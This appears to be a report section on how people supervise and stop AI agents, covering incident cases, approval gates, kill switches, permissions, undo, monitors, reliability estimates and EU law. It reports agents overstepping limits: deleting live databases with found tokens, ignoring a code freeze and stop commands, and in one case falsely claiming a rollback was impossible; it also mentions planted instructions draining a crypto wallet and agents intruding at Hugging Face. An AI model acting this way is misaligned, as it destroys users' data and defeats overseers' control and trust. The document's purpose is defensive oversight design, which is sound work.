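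There is good evidence that people take shortcuts with agents, as the developers who trusted passing tests did, but these people may still be able to check the work properly. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence that people lose this ability comes mainly from users' own reports and from research into automation and AI use in general. They cite an early study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced connectivity between brain regions. This finding concerns brain activity during writing and does not show that these people would later miss more errors in an agent's work.

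The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues found little evidence of a decline. Participants who regularly delegated work to agents fixed silent defects about as often as those who didn't, and the group improved between rounds. But the experiment was small and lasted a single session, so it is weak evidence against the argument. One person in the researchers' preliminary interviews did say that their coding skills were getting rusty.

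The effect on training is more speculative. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred models that agreed with them, but they cite no case of an agent that learned to take advantage of tired supervisors. They describe the loop only as potential. A proper test of their main claim would follow two groups for a year, one supervising an agent and the other doing the same work by hand. Both groups would look for similar planted errors at the start and end of the year.

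They also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and the user has to authorise what it does. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that adapting is impossible. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They respond that people need critical judgement to use an explanation, and that explanations can increase trust even when it isn't justified. The checklist in the trace studies is a small example, since participants who missed an error felt more confident when they had it.

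They disagree with those who expect better-behaved agents to make supervision unnecessary, because nobody has yet demonstrated such agents and current rules require supervision anyway. Their case for helping supervisors is stronger than their claim that the work harms supervisors, because people already miss many errors, whether or not their abilities are declining.

### Aids for the reviewer

One obvious way to help supervisors notice errors is to show them only the evidence that matters. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) developed a program that sorts the record of an agent's work into what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it responded. A separate AI model then reads the sorted record and picks out decisions the user should verify. The researchers tested this on real programming sessions in which a user had objected to something, but showed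 the model only what came before the objection.

Sorting the evidence made seven of the eight models tested better at identifying these decisions, but no model scored above 0.52 out of 1. A supervisor who looked only at the decisions a model picked out would therefore miss many that deserved her attention. The test measured only AI models, and sorting the evidence may not help people in the same way. In the trace studies, an aid that directed people to the evidence saved time but didn't help them find more errors.

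Changing when supervisors get involved may not help them correct errors. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison of ways to supervise computer-using agents. The method had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on how well they could correct them. Fewer problematic actions would still help, even if users got no better at correcting the rest.

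Mitchell and colleagues proposed but did not test prompts that would make supervisors think before they approve an agent's work. A supervisor could write down her own answer before she sees the agent's, or respond to a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Dissanayake and colleagues cite research in which similar methods reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice, but deciding whether to accept advice is simpler than reviewing hours of an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues also note early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce their overreliance.

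Asking supervisors to explain their verdicts may achieve little. In the third trace study, participants had to explain every verdict after giving it, and they still accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Someone who has already decided can easily write that the steps seem logical. It would be more useful to ask supervisors what they will test and what result would show an error, since most of the programmers who missed a defect never got as far as a relevant test. Nobody has yet shown that this works with agents.

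Such a prompt also takes time, so it makes little sense for the hundreds of harmless requests an agent may send in a day, but it is easier to justify before an irreversible deletion. The engineer could choose three customers who received refunds and write down their balances from the old database before she opens the agent's report. She then looks up the same customers in the new database. If a balance differs, she keeps the old database until she knows why. If all three match, she has ruled out the refund error for those customers, but she still has to think of what else the agent could have misunderstood.

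## Stopping an AI agent before its action takes effect

The engineer has looked up three refunded customers and found a wrong balance, so she knows the old database must stay. If the agent needs her permission to delete it, she only has to refuse. But if the agent doesn't have to wait, she may see in the log that it has just started the deletion. Even if she presses stop at once, she can still lose the database if the deletion finishes first or if pressing stop does nothing.

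### Counting late and failed stops

Wang and colleagues, who sorted 695 incidents, count these two failures separately, as "no timely intervention" and "intervention or handoff failure".

The team searched 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents for the names of known products, the tag "agentic", and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each one against the news reports behind it and dropped 255, for instance because no real agent was involved or nothing had gone wrong, which left 695. To estimate how many incidents they had missed, they screened 280 of the records the search had not returned and found 23 that qualified. At that rate, the databases would hold roughly 230 further incidents, so the 695 are probably about three quarters of the relevant ones.

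| | Agent led the work | User took part throughout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timely intervention | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Attempted stop or handover failed | 17 | 25 | 42 |
| All incidents | 242 | 453 | 695 |

Two researchers independently coded 139 of the incidents to test whether they read them the same way. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which they agreed and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa was 0.91 for both categories. Since most incidents don't involve a late intervention, two coders would agree on about 84% of cases by chance alone. A kappa of 0.91 then means that they disagreed on only about two of the 139. Wang and colleagues therefore applied their categories consistently, although consistent coding can't correct a news report that got the facts wrong.

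In 25 of the 42 failed attempts, the user was taking part in an exchange, typically with a chatbot that carried on after the user objected, so not all of the failures involved a stop control that failed to work.

These counts can't be used to calculate how often stops fail without knowing how many times people tried to stop an agent, including the successes that nobody reported. The 42 failures could come from a hundred attempts or a million. Journalists also favour severe cases and consumer products, and companies rarely publicise errors they catch internally. The contrast between 54 and 6 is also hard to interpret, because the incidents in which the agent led the work are mostly recent, and agents became much more capable over the decade the records cover.

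### A deletion in nine seconds

PocketOS, the firm that lost its database in nine seconds, sells booking software to car rental companies. Its coding agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when its credentials failed. According to the founder, Jeremy Crane, quoted in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the agent decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database, and Railway's system deleted it without requiring confirmation.

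*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, suggests that faster reactions would hardly have helped. The agent had found an access token, a string of characters that works like a key, on the user's machine. It used the token to send Railway a single command, and Railway's servers began the deletion immediately. The deletion then continued independently of the agent, so closing the program a second later would probably have changed nothing. ICAEW, an accountancy body, reports that Crane was monitoring the agent and could do nothing. Even if he was watching at that moment, he could have prevented the deletion only before the agent sent the command, and nothing made the agent wait for him.

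The data loss turned out to be temporary. PocketOS kept its backups on the same volume as its data, and Crane believed that his newest usable copy was three months old, so he began rebuilding bookings from payment, calendar and email records. But Railway also kept off-site backups in case of disaster. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Railway confirmed this by email, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The case is still good evidence that a supervisor can have no time to act.

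A supervisor can sometimes save files by stopping a fast deletion partway. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At a steady 480 files a second, a supervisor who stopped the agent after ten seconds would lose 4,800 files and save the other 43,200.

### Stop commands without effect

Summer Yue, the Meta director whose agent deleted her email, had more time than Crane and had also set a limit beforehand. She had told the agent to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and to take no action until she told it to (Huang, 2026, *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*). The agent's memory system dropped this instruction.

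It isn't clear why her later stop commands also failed, but both the instruction and the commands were messages that the agent had to process and act on. Ending the program on her computer worked because it did not require the agent to do anything.

Wang and colleagues found that people who regained control generally did so by a different route from the one they used to give instructions. A German man whose Alexa speaker was playing loud music at two in the morning could not use his phone to stop it. His neighbours called the police, who entered the flat and unplugged the speaker.

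Even when a stop command works, it can come too late for actions already under way. At an Australian telecommunications firm, a fault-management program repeatedly sent out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and stopping it did not call back the technicians who had already left.

### A freeze that locked nothing

Jason Lemkin, the founder whose database Replit's agent deleted, had intervened beforehand by declaring a freeze on changes and writing important limits in capital letters. By Huang's account, the agent still deleted 1,206 records about executives on the ninth day of the project.

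He had intervened clearly and in time, but the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still change the live database. Wang and colleagues describe a prohibition typed into a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against others. They use this case to illustrate another category, "insufficient control", which covers 81 incidents. The 60 and the 42 may therefore not include every case in which someone failed to restrain a system.

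The agent also wrongly reported that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, was impossible. Vanlightly writes that Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. If he had believed the agent, he might not have tried to recover it.

According to Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced three changes: automatic separation of development databases from live ones, better rollback, and a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking their live code. With separate databases, an agent that ignores a freeze can still damage the development database but not the live one.

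### An intrusion traced a week later

A supervisor can also fail to stop an agent because she doesn't know it is doing anything wrong. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

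OpenAI made the connection nine days after the intrusion began in July and seven days after it ended. Even a perfect stop button at OpenAI would not have helped during the three days of the intrusion unless someone there had known to press it.

### How agents differ from cars

A driver who gets a takeover request usually has several seconds to deal with a hazard, but an AI agent can do damage in one command, as at PocketOS, or over weeks. Wang and colleagues describe an Anthropic agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers talked it into discounts, free goods and eventually prices of zero, until the business went broke.

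Unlike a car's departure from its lane, an agent's failure may also be gradual. No single discount ruined the vending agent's business. Huang makes a similar point about approvals. A user may find each of forty-seven steps acceptable when she approves it, even though together they lead to something she never wanted. A supervisor who waits for one obviously dangerous act may wait too long, so she needs limits on totals, such as how much money the business may lose in a day.

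Supervisors also cannot see much of an agent's work, whereas a driver can usually see the hazard. One user asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. An attacker planted instructions in a trading agent's queue, and nobody saw them until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the wallet.

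An advantage of supervising AI agents is that some of their actions, unlike a collision, can be undone. Whether a supervisor can undo an action depends on what it leaves intact, such as an earlier version of a file, which a programmer can restore in seconds.

A driver also supervises only one car, while an engineer may supervise many agents at once. Suppose an engineer's agents call her at random, on average five times an hour, and each call takes her six minutes. She is busy half the time, so half the calls have to wait, and the average wait over all calls is three minutes. If she takes on more agents and gets eight calls an hour, 80% of calls have to wait and the average wait rises to twelve minutes. An agent that can do harm within ten minutes of calling her is then much more dangerous, even though she handles each call as quickly as before.

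### Pausing before an irreversible action

The simplest protection is to hold certain actions until a person approves them. Someone first lists the irreversible actions. A program outside the agent then checks each command against the list, holds any that match, and shows the supervisor the exact command and what it will affect.

Partnership on AI's report *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists making financial transactions, sending messages, and deleting or overwriting data as examples of irreversible actions. It recommends stronger controls when more is at stake, when an action is hard to reverse, and when the agent has more freedom to choose its tools or remember earlier sessions.

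Each pause delays the agent, and the list of actions that require approval has to be complete. A financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records without needing approval after someone disguised the request as routine administration. A list that contained only deletions would not have paused the export, because the firm kept its records. The pause must also cover every way the agent can take an action, including commands it sends directly to another company's servers. If the list is too long, the supervisor may get so many requests that she approves them out of habit.

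### A stop that doesn't pass through the agent

A supervisor needs a stop button that works even if the agent ignores her instructions. When she presses it, a separate program should end the agent's process and any others the agent has started, then cancel the agent's access tokens so that nothing it left running elsewhere can continue. The button has to work on whatever device she is likely to have with her, which for Yue was her phone.

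Stopping the agent this abruptly may leave some records half written. The company can reduce this risk by having the agent work in small batches that either complete or change nothing, though this takes more work to set up and may slow the migration. It should also practise stopping the agent on a test system, since otherwise the engineer may first learn in an emergency that her account lacks permission to end the process.

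An external stop can't recall a command that another system has already accepted, so it would not have saved PocketOS's database. It would probably have saved most of Yue's email.

### Narrow permissions

If an agent lacks permission to delete a database, no supervisor has to stop it in time. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace or a single project, and can restrict a project token to one environment. The token in the PocketOS case covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option gave the token more access than the work required.

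An agent with a restricted token can still exceed its limits if it finds a more powerful token in a nearby file or, like Amazon's Kiro, inherits an engineer's access. The company therefore also has to keep other tokens out of the agent's reach. A forgotten token is less dangerous if it expires quickly.

Narrow permissions take time to set up, and an agent will sometimes stop because it lacks access to something it needs. Under pressure, someone may then give it access to everything. Permissions also can't prevent an agent from misusing the access it needs. For example, an agent allowed to write to the new database can still record refunds as cancellations.

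The agent needs only to read the old database for the migration, so the engineer can withhold permission to delete it until she has finished her comparison. If she forgets about the deletion, the company pays to keep the old database for longer, but no customer loses a record.

### Undo that works on the agent's route

An undo function gives the supervisor more time to intervene, because she can stop a deletion until it becomes permanent. Railway already had such a function when PocketOS lost its database. If a customer deleted a volume through the dashboard, the website where people manage their data, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it. But the agent sent its command through the API, the connection that programs use, and Railway erased the volume immediately.

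Eleven days earlier, another customer had discovered that Railway's 48-hour delay applied only to deletions through the dashboard. An employee explained this in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, after the customer asked whether a volume lost on 13 April could be restored. Railway extended the delay to the API after the PocketOS case.

A company should test whether it can undo an agent's actions, and the test should use the same kind of command the agent would use. In one incident that Wang and colleagues describe, Google's agent Antigravity deleted an entire drive partition while clearing a project's cache. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. To test for this, an engineer should delete a copy of a database the way the agent would, restore it, and compare the result with the original. The company should also keep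 backups where the agent can't access them.

Undoing an agent's actions requires stored copies of data, including data that customers may have asked the company to erase. The option to undo also expires. If an agent deletes a database at five on a Friday afternoon and the deletion can be undone for 48 hours, an engineer who notices on Monday morning is too late. Some actions have consequences that no stored copy can reverse. While testing what a gym's booking system allowed, one agent removed a stranger from the waiting list and then could not give the person their place back.

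### Automated detection

Partnership on AI recommends real-time failure detection, in which a program tracks the agent's behaviour, flags anything unusual, and either halts the agent or calls a person. No single check catches everything, so it proposes checks before an action, while it runs, and across several steps. For example, a check across several steps could count deletions, and if one had halted Yue's agent after 20 messages, she would have lost 20 instead of more than 200.

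The program has to halt the agent before alerting the supervisor. If it only sends an alert, a deletion that takes nine seconds will finish before most people can respond.

Partnership on AI warns that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it, and that a poorly adjusted monitoring system may overwhelm people with alerts or miss serious failures. False alarms are hard to avoid when harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector flags 95% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones. It will raise about 21 alerts per 1,000 actions, and about one of them will be real. Reviewing them at six minutes each will take a supervisor about two hours, and she will have good reason to expect the next alert to be false.

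Making the detector less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but the detector would also miss more harmful actions. Even a more sensitive detector couldn't recognise every error. A simple rule can alert the engineer to a deletion, but it doesn't check whether the new database is correct or contains silent defects, so she has to decide whether the deletion should go ahead.

### When nobody answers

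Pausing an agent's command protects a database only if the pause has no time limit. If the agent asks for permission at three in the morning and the engineer is asleep, a timer may alert a second person, but it must never let the command run without approval.

Waiting is worthwhile if the loss it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. If a night's delay costs $2,000 and a morning review could prevent a $1 million loss, the agent should wait unless the chance of that loss is below 0.2%. The company will rarely know the chance that precisely, which is another reason to wait when the possible loss is large.

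Stopping isn't always safe, since a badly timed halt can leave the records split between two databases. The company has to decide in advance what state the system should stop in. For instance, the system could finish the current table, send all new orders to the old database, and then wait.

The delays will also annoy people. After a few mornings of finding the agent idle since 3 a.m., a manager may ask for requests to be approved automatically after an hour without a reply. The agent would then delete the old database on nights when nobody was there to check the new one.

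## Estimating and testing a supervisor's reliability

Before the manager lets the agent delete the database without the engineer's answer, he should know how much protection her answer gives. Relying on her makes sense if she would stop nearly every wrong deletion, but the company needs other protection too if she would stop one in three. He can estimate her reliability from the steps of an intervention or test it.

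### Multiplying the steps

Suppose an alert reminds her of the deletion, and the stop control almost never fails. She still has to open the log, recognise the problem, work out what the agent has done, decide, and press stop. If she succeeds at each of these five steps 95% of the time, given that the earlier ones went well, her chance of completing them all is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

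She would fail almost one time in four, although no single step looks unreliable. The numbers are illustrative.

If she recognises only half of the problems while the other four steps stay at 0.95, her overall chance of success drops to 0.41. Making those four steps perfect would raise it only to 0.50. Improving recognition from 0.50 to 0.62 would raise it slightly more. A gain of one percentage point helps most at the weakest step, because the gain is multiplied by the other steps' chances of success, and their product is largest when the weakest step is left out. But a stronger step may be so much cheaper to improve that the company should start there.

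The programmers who reviewed a coding agent's work were weak at producing evidence of the hidden defect, which they did in only half of the tasks. If they had always produced it, and had still recognised and fixed defects at the same rates, their tests would have led to a repair in 74% of tasks instead of 37%.

The manager can't use rates from different studies in such a calculation. Each rate has to apply to the same kind of supervisor, under the same conditions, in cases where the earlier steps succeeded.

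### Dependence between two people

Nuclear engineers estimate the same kind of probability in human reliability analysis, because a reactor's safety depends partly on its operators. One widely used method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in a handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An analyst divides a job into tasks, gives each task a basic probability of error as if the task stood alone, and multiplies the probabilities along each path that leads to success or failure.

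The analyst also has to allow for dependence, which means that failing at one task changes the chance of failing at the next. Successes then tend to occur together, and so do failures. This makes overall failure less likely when every task has to go well, but more likely when one success is enough, as when two supervisors look for the same fault.

Let N be the share of failures that each supervisor misses when working alone. THERP offers five formulas for the chance that the second supervisor misses a failure the first has already missed. The last two columns assume that N is 10%:

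| Dependence | Chance that the second also misses it | With N = 10% | Failures missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 23% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

If one supervisor misses 10% of failures, adding a second reduces missed failures to only 5.5% when there is high dependence between the two. A company that assumes they are independent would expect 1%.

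Analysts choose the level of dependence by judgement. The handbook's example is a man checking his own tax return. If he immediately re-adds a column in the same order, dependence is high, and he will probably repeat any mistake. If he adds it from the bottom up, dependence is low. If he waits a day and starts over, his arithmetic is practically independent of the first attempt. But if he misunderstood an ambiguous instruction, he will probably misunderstand it the next day too. A tax firm that receives false but believable records from a customer depends completely on those records, however carefully it calculates.

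A second engineer who only reads the agent's report is in the same position as the tax firm. If the agent wrongly reports that all tables match, both engineers will believe it. The second engineer's check would be more independent if she compared customers' balances in the two databases herself. Swain and Guttmann also advise analysts to assume more dependence between people with similar training, status and responsibilities. An accountant might therefore add more to the first engineer's check than a teammate would, at least for errors in refunds.

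The formulas have little data behind them. The handbook's intermediate values were chosen because they gave believable results. It describes them as interim and instructs analysts to use real data wherever they have any. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that analysts have nevertheless applied the equations unchanged for more than forty years.

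Yang and Park have begun to estimate dependence from the errors of students who operated a simulated reactor. On a scale where THERP's high dependence is 50%, their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%. But each estimate comes from only 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in just one or two of those. One estimate of 100% rests on a single student who got both actions wrong. The students were also acting after their own errors, not a colleague's. The 5.5% is therefore a good reason to doubt the 1%, but nobody has measured it in pairs of supervisors.

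In IDHEAS-DEP, a later NRC method, analysts identify what connects two failures and how the first changes the conditions for the second. The manager can do something similar without a formula by asking what could make both engineers miss the same fault.

### When a second supervisor helps

THERP's formulas leave the first supervisor's miss rate at 10%, but people may check less when they know someone else is checking too. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which people cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's performance to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The partners' combined results were no better than one person's.

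Social loafing is the tendency of people to put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. It disappeared when people working in pairs expected feedback on their own performance. Each then checked about as much as someone working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* describes similar loafing in people who had only heard that a crewmate was monitoring the same system.

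This loss can cancel the benefit of a second supervisor. Suppose two engineers would each find 90% of failures working alone. If each finds 25% fewer because they rely on each other, each finds 67.5% and misses 32.5%. Even if their misses are independent, together they still miss 10.6% of failures, slightly more than the 10% that either would have missed alone.

Two people who share a screen may not catch many more errors than one. In *Automation*, Skitka compared how 48 pairs of students and 48 students working alone handled simulated flights. An automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions, and having a partner made no measurable difference. However, only one member of each pair could press the buttons, and the other also had to solve multiplication problems. The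 experiment is therefore a poor guide to how well two engineers would catch errors if they reviewed the same work separately.

The second engineer should reach her verdict before she sees the first engineer's, and she should use different evidence where possible. Each engineer should also get feedback on her own results. Otherwise the company may pay for two reviews and get no more protection than one would provide.

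### Testing with planted faults

The manager can measure the engineer's reliability by having someone plant faults in the agent's work. Giving her the same job to do by hand would not be a fair substitute, because an engineer who would notice an incomplete table while copying it herself may still overlook it when an agent does the copying. In another of Skitka's experiments, students working without an automated aid missed an average of 0.18 of six events, while students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the same events when it failed to announce them.

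The planted faults should resemble the agent's real ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run, long before its effect became visible. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents mostly ignored it. These figures may not describe other agents, because an AI model did the analysis and the sample contained no successful runs. They still suggest planting some faults about an hour into a six-hour migration and leaving a clue in the log, instead of always putting an obvious error just before the deletion.

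For each planted fault, the company should record whether the engineer detected it and how long she took, measured from when the evidence first became available to when her intervention took effect. If she never responds, that counts as a failure. The company should also record whether she intervened correctly, since she might stop the agent for an unrelated reason or correct the wrong table. It should count her false stops on work without a planted fault, after checking that the work was sound.

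Announced drills make supervisors seem more reliable than they are. If a manager tells an engineer about a test at two o'clock, the engineer doesn't have to remember to check the agent's log, and she has good reason to suspect an error. Suppose she normally opens the log in time for 60% of faults and recognises 80% of those. An announced drill would measure a detection rate close to 80%, but in ordinary work she would catch only 48% of faults.

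A supervisor should know that the company runs drills with planted faults, but not when. Each drill has to run on a copy of the database, or behind a block that prevents real damage if she misses the fault. Once she has responded, someone should promptly tell her whether it was a drill. If she has to guess, she may treat a real failure as another drill. The planted faults may also keep her attentive, as inserted signals can during long monitoring tasks, so her detection rate could fall if the drills stop.

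### How many tests are enough

A supervisor who passes every drill may still miss many real faults. If she misses a share p, her chance of catching n faults in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided that the trials are independent. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below some limit, the company needs enough trials that a supervisor at the limit would have no more than a 5% chance of a perfect score:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

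A supervisor has to catch about 3/p faults in a row to establish, with 95% confidence, that her miss rate is below a small value p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a miss rate below 1%, she has to catch about 300 in a row. If she misses one, the test needs about 475 faults in total. Ten catches in a row are compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%.

At one drill a week, 300 drills would take almost six years, and both the agent and the engineer would change a lot by the end. If the company ran them all in a month, faults would become so common that she would look for them more than usual. The company could combine the results of 30 supervisors who each do ten drills, but this would measure the group's average and could hide one person who misses far more faults than the rest. Planting the same fault 300 times would show only whether supervisors can find that fault.

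Poor performance takes far fewer trials to detect. A supervisor who misses only 1% of faults has about a 0.4% chance of missing two or more out of ten. If the engineer misses two of her first ten, the manager can safely reject the claim that she misses only 1%. He should then find out where she failed, because a missed alert and a misread balance need different remedies.

### How many agents one person can supervise

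A test shows how reliable a supervisor is only at the workload she had during the test. An engineer who catches a fault while supervising one agent may never open the log that shows it if five other agents are waiting for her. To estimate how busy she is, the company can multiply the number of calls for her attention per hour by the average length of a call in hours. If the result is greater than one, calls arrive faster than she can deal with them.

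Researchers who study people controlling several robots use the term fan-out for the largest number of machines one person can manage. Let W be the average time an agent works without needing her, and H the average time she spends on it when it calls. Then

fan-out = W / H + 1

If an agent works for 45 minutes between calls and each call takes an engineer nine minutes, she can supervise six agents, which is a fan-out of six. After she deals with the first agent, the other five take 45 minutes, and then the first calls again.

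This is an upper limit and a poor target, because the engineer would have no break and some agents would have to wait when calls came unevenly. The nine minutes may also leave out the time she needs to remember what each agent was doing. If that takes another six minutes, H becomes 15 and the fan-out falls to four. To limit calls to half her time, the company should give her only two agents. Each would call about once an hour, so she would spend about 30 minutes of each hour on calls.

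Even two agents may be too many if she also has to look for mistakes they don't detect, since they won't call her about those. If she spends ten minutes an hour checking each agent's work, the two agents take up 50 minutes of every hour. The company should run its drills at this workload and repeat them before giving her a third agent.

### What the law requires

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, human oversight of high-risk AI systems "shall aim to prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly risks that remain after a company has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises the abilities Article 14 expects of supervisors. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or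 override the output, and stop the system safely.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, they were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by EU product legislation, such as medical devices. A bank that uses AI to assess loan applicants will have to comply from December 2027. An agent that only moves customer records between databases probably isn't high-risk, so Article 14 may never apply to the engineer's work.

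Article 14 requires companies to make effective oversight possible, but it doesn't set a share of failures that supervisors must catch or require drills to measure that share. A supervisor can have every ability the article lists and still approve a wrong decision. One of those abilities, awareness of automation bias, helps only partly. When Skitka taught participants about the errors people make with automated aids, they followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they overlooked just as many unannounced events. Telling people that they must verify every instruction had no measurable effect on either kind of error.

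For certain biometric identifications, Article 14 requires at least two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and migration. Confirming separately should make their judgments less dependent on each other. But even here, the company doesn't have to show how many false matches they would catch together.

EU data protection law also restricts decisions made by machines alone. *The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 opinion article from the World Economic Forum, says regulators expect a human reviewer to have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data. It argues that lawmakers should go further and require reviewers to demonstrate that they can override the system and to regularly practice doing the work without it.

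### For and against relying on supervisors

The best argument for requiring human oversight is that people can catch problems nobody anticipated when designing the technical safeguards. They can also judge whether a decision is fair, which a test of the system's accuracy may not reveal. A supervisor can be useful without being highly reliable. If an agent makes a harmful mistake in one job out of 500 and its supervisor catches 40% of these mistakes, the rate of harm falls to about one job in 830. Lawmakers have reason not to require the same detection rate in every field, because supervising a medical scan differs greatly from supervising a loan decision.

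A company may assume it has much more protection than it does. If the manager believed that the engineer caught 99% of mistakes, he would expect harm in one job out of 50,000. If she actually caught 40%, harm would be sixty times as likely as he expected, and he might give the agent permissions it should not have. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can erode a user's ability to control an AI system. Gaube and colleagues consider automation bias most serious when poorly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. The company can then blame the engineer for a deletion she had no realistic chance of stopping.

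This is a stronger argument against unproven oversight than against oversight itself. Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and a law could adopt the same standard. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue that a takeover button does not prove effective control. They would let an agent do more only where evidence shows that people or programs can detect its failures and recover from them safely.

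If the law required companies to test supervisors, some might test them on easy faults or train them only to pass the drills, and small firms could not run hundreds of trials. A regulator could reduce these problems by having someone outside the company choose the faults and by requiring more evidence from companies that rely more heavily on their supervisors. For example, a few drills may be enough if a firm keeps a deleted database for a month and can restore it. If the agent can erase the only copy as soon as an engineer approves, no realistic number of drills would show that the engineer's approval is safe enough, and the regulator should require a backup instead.
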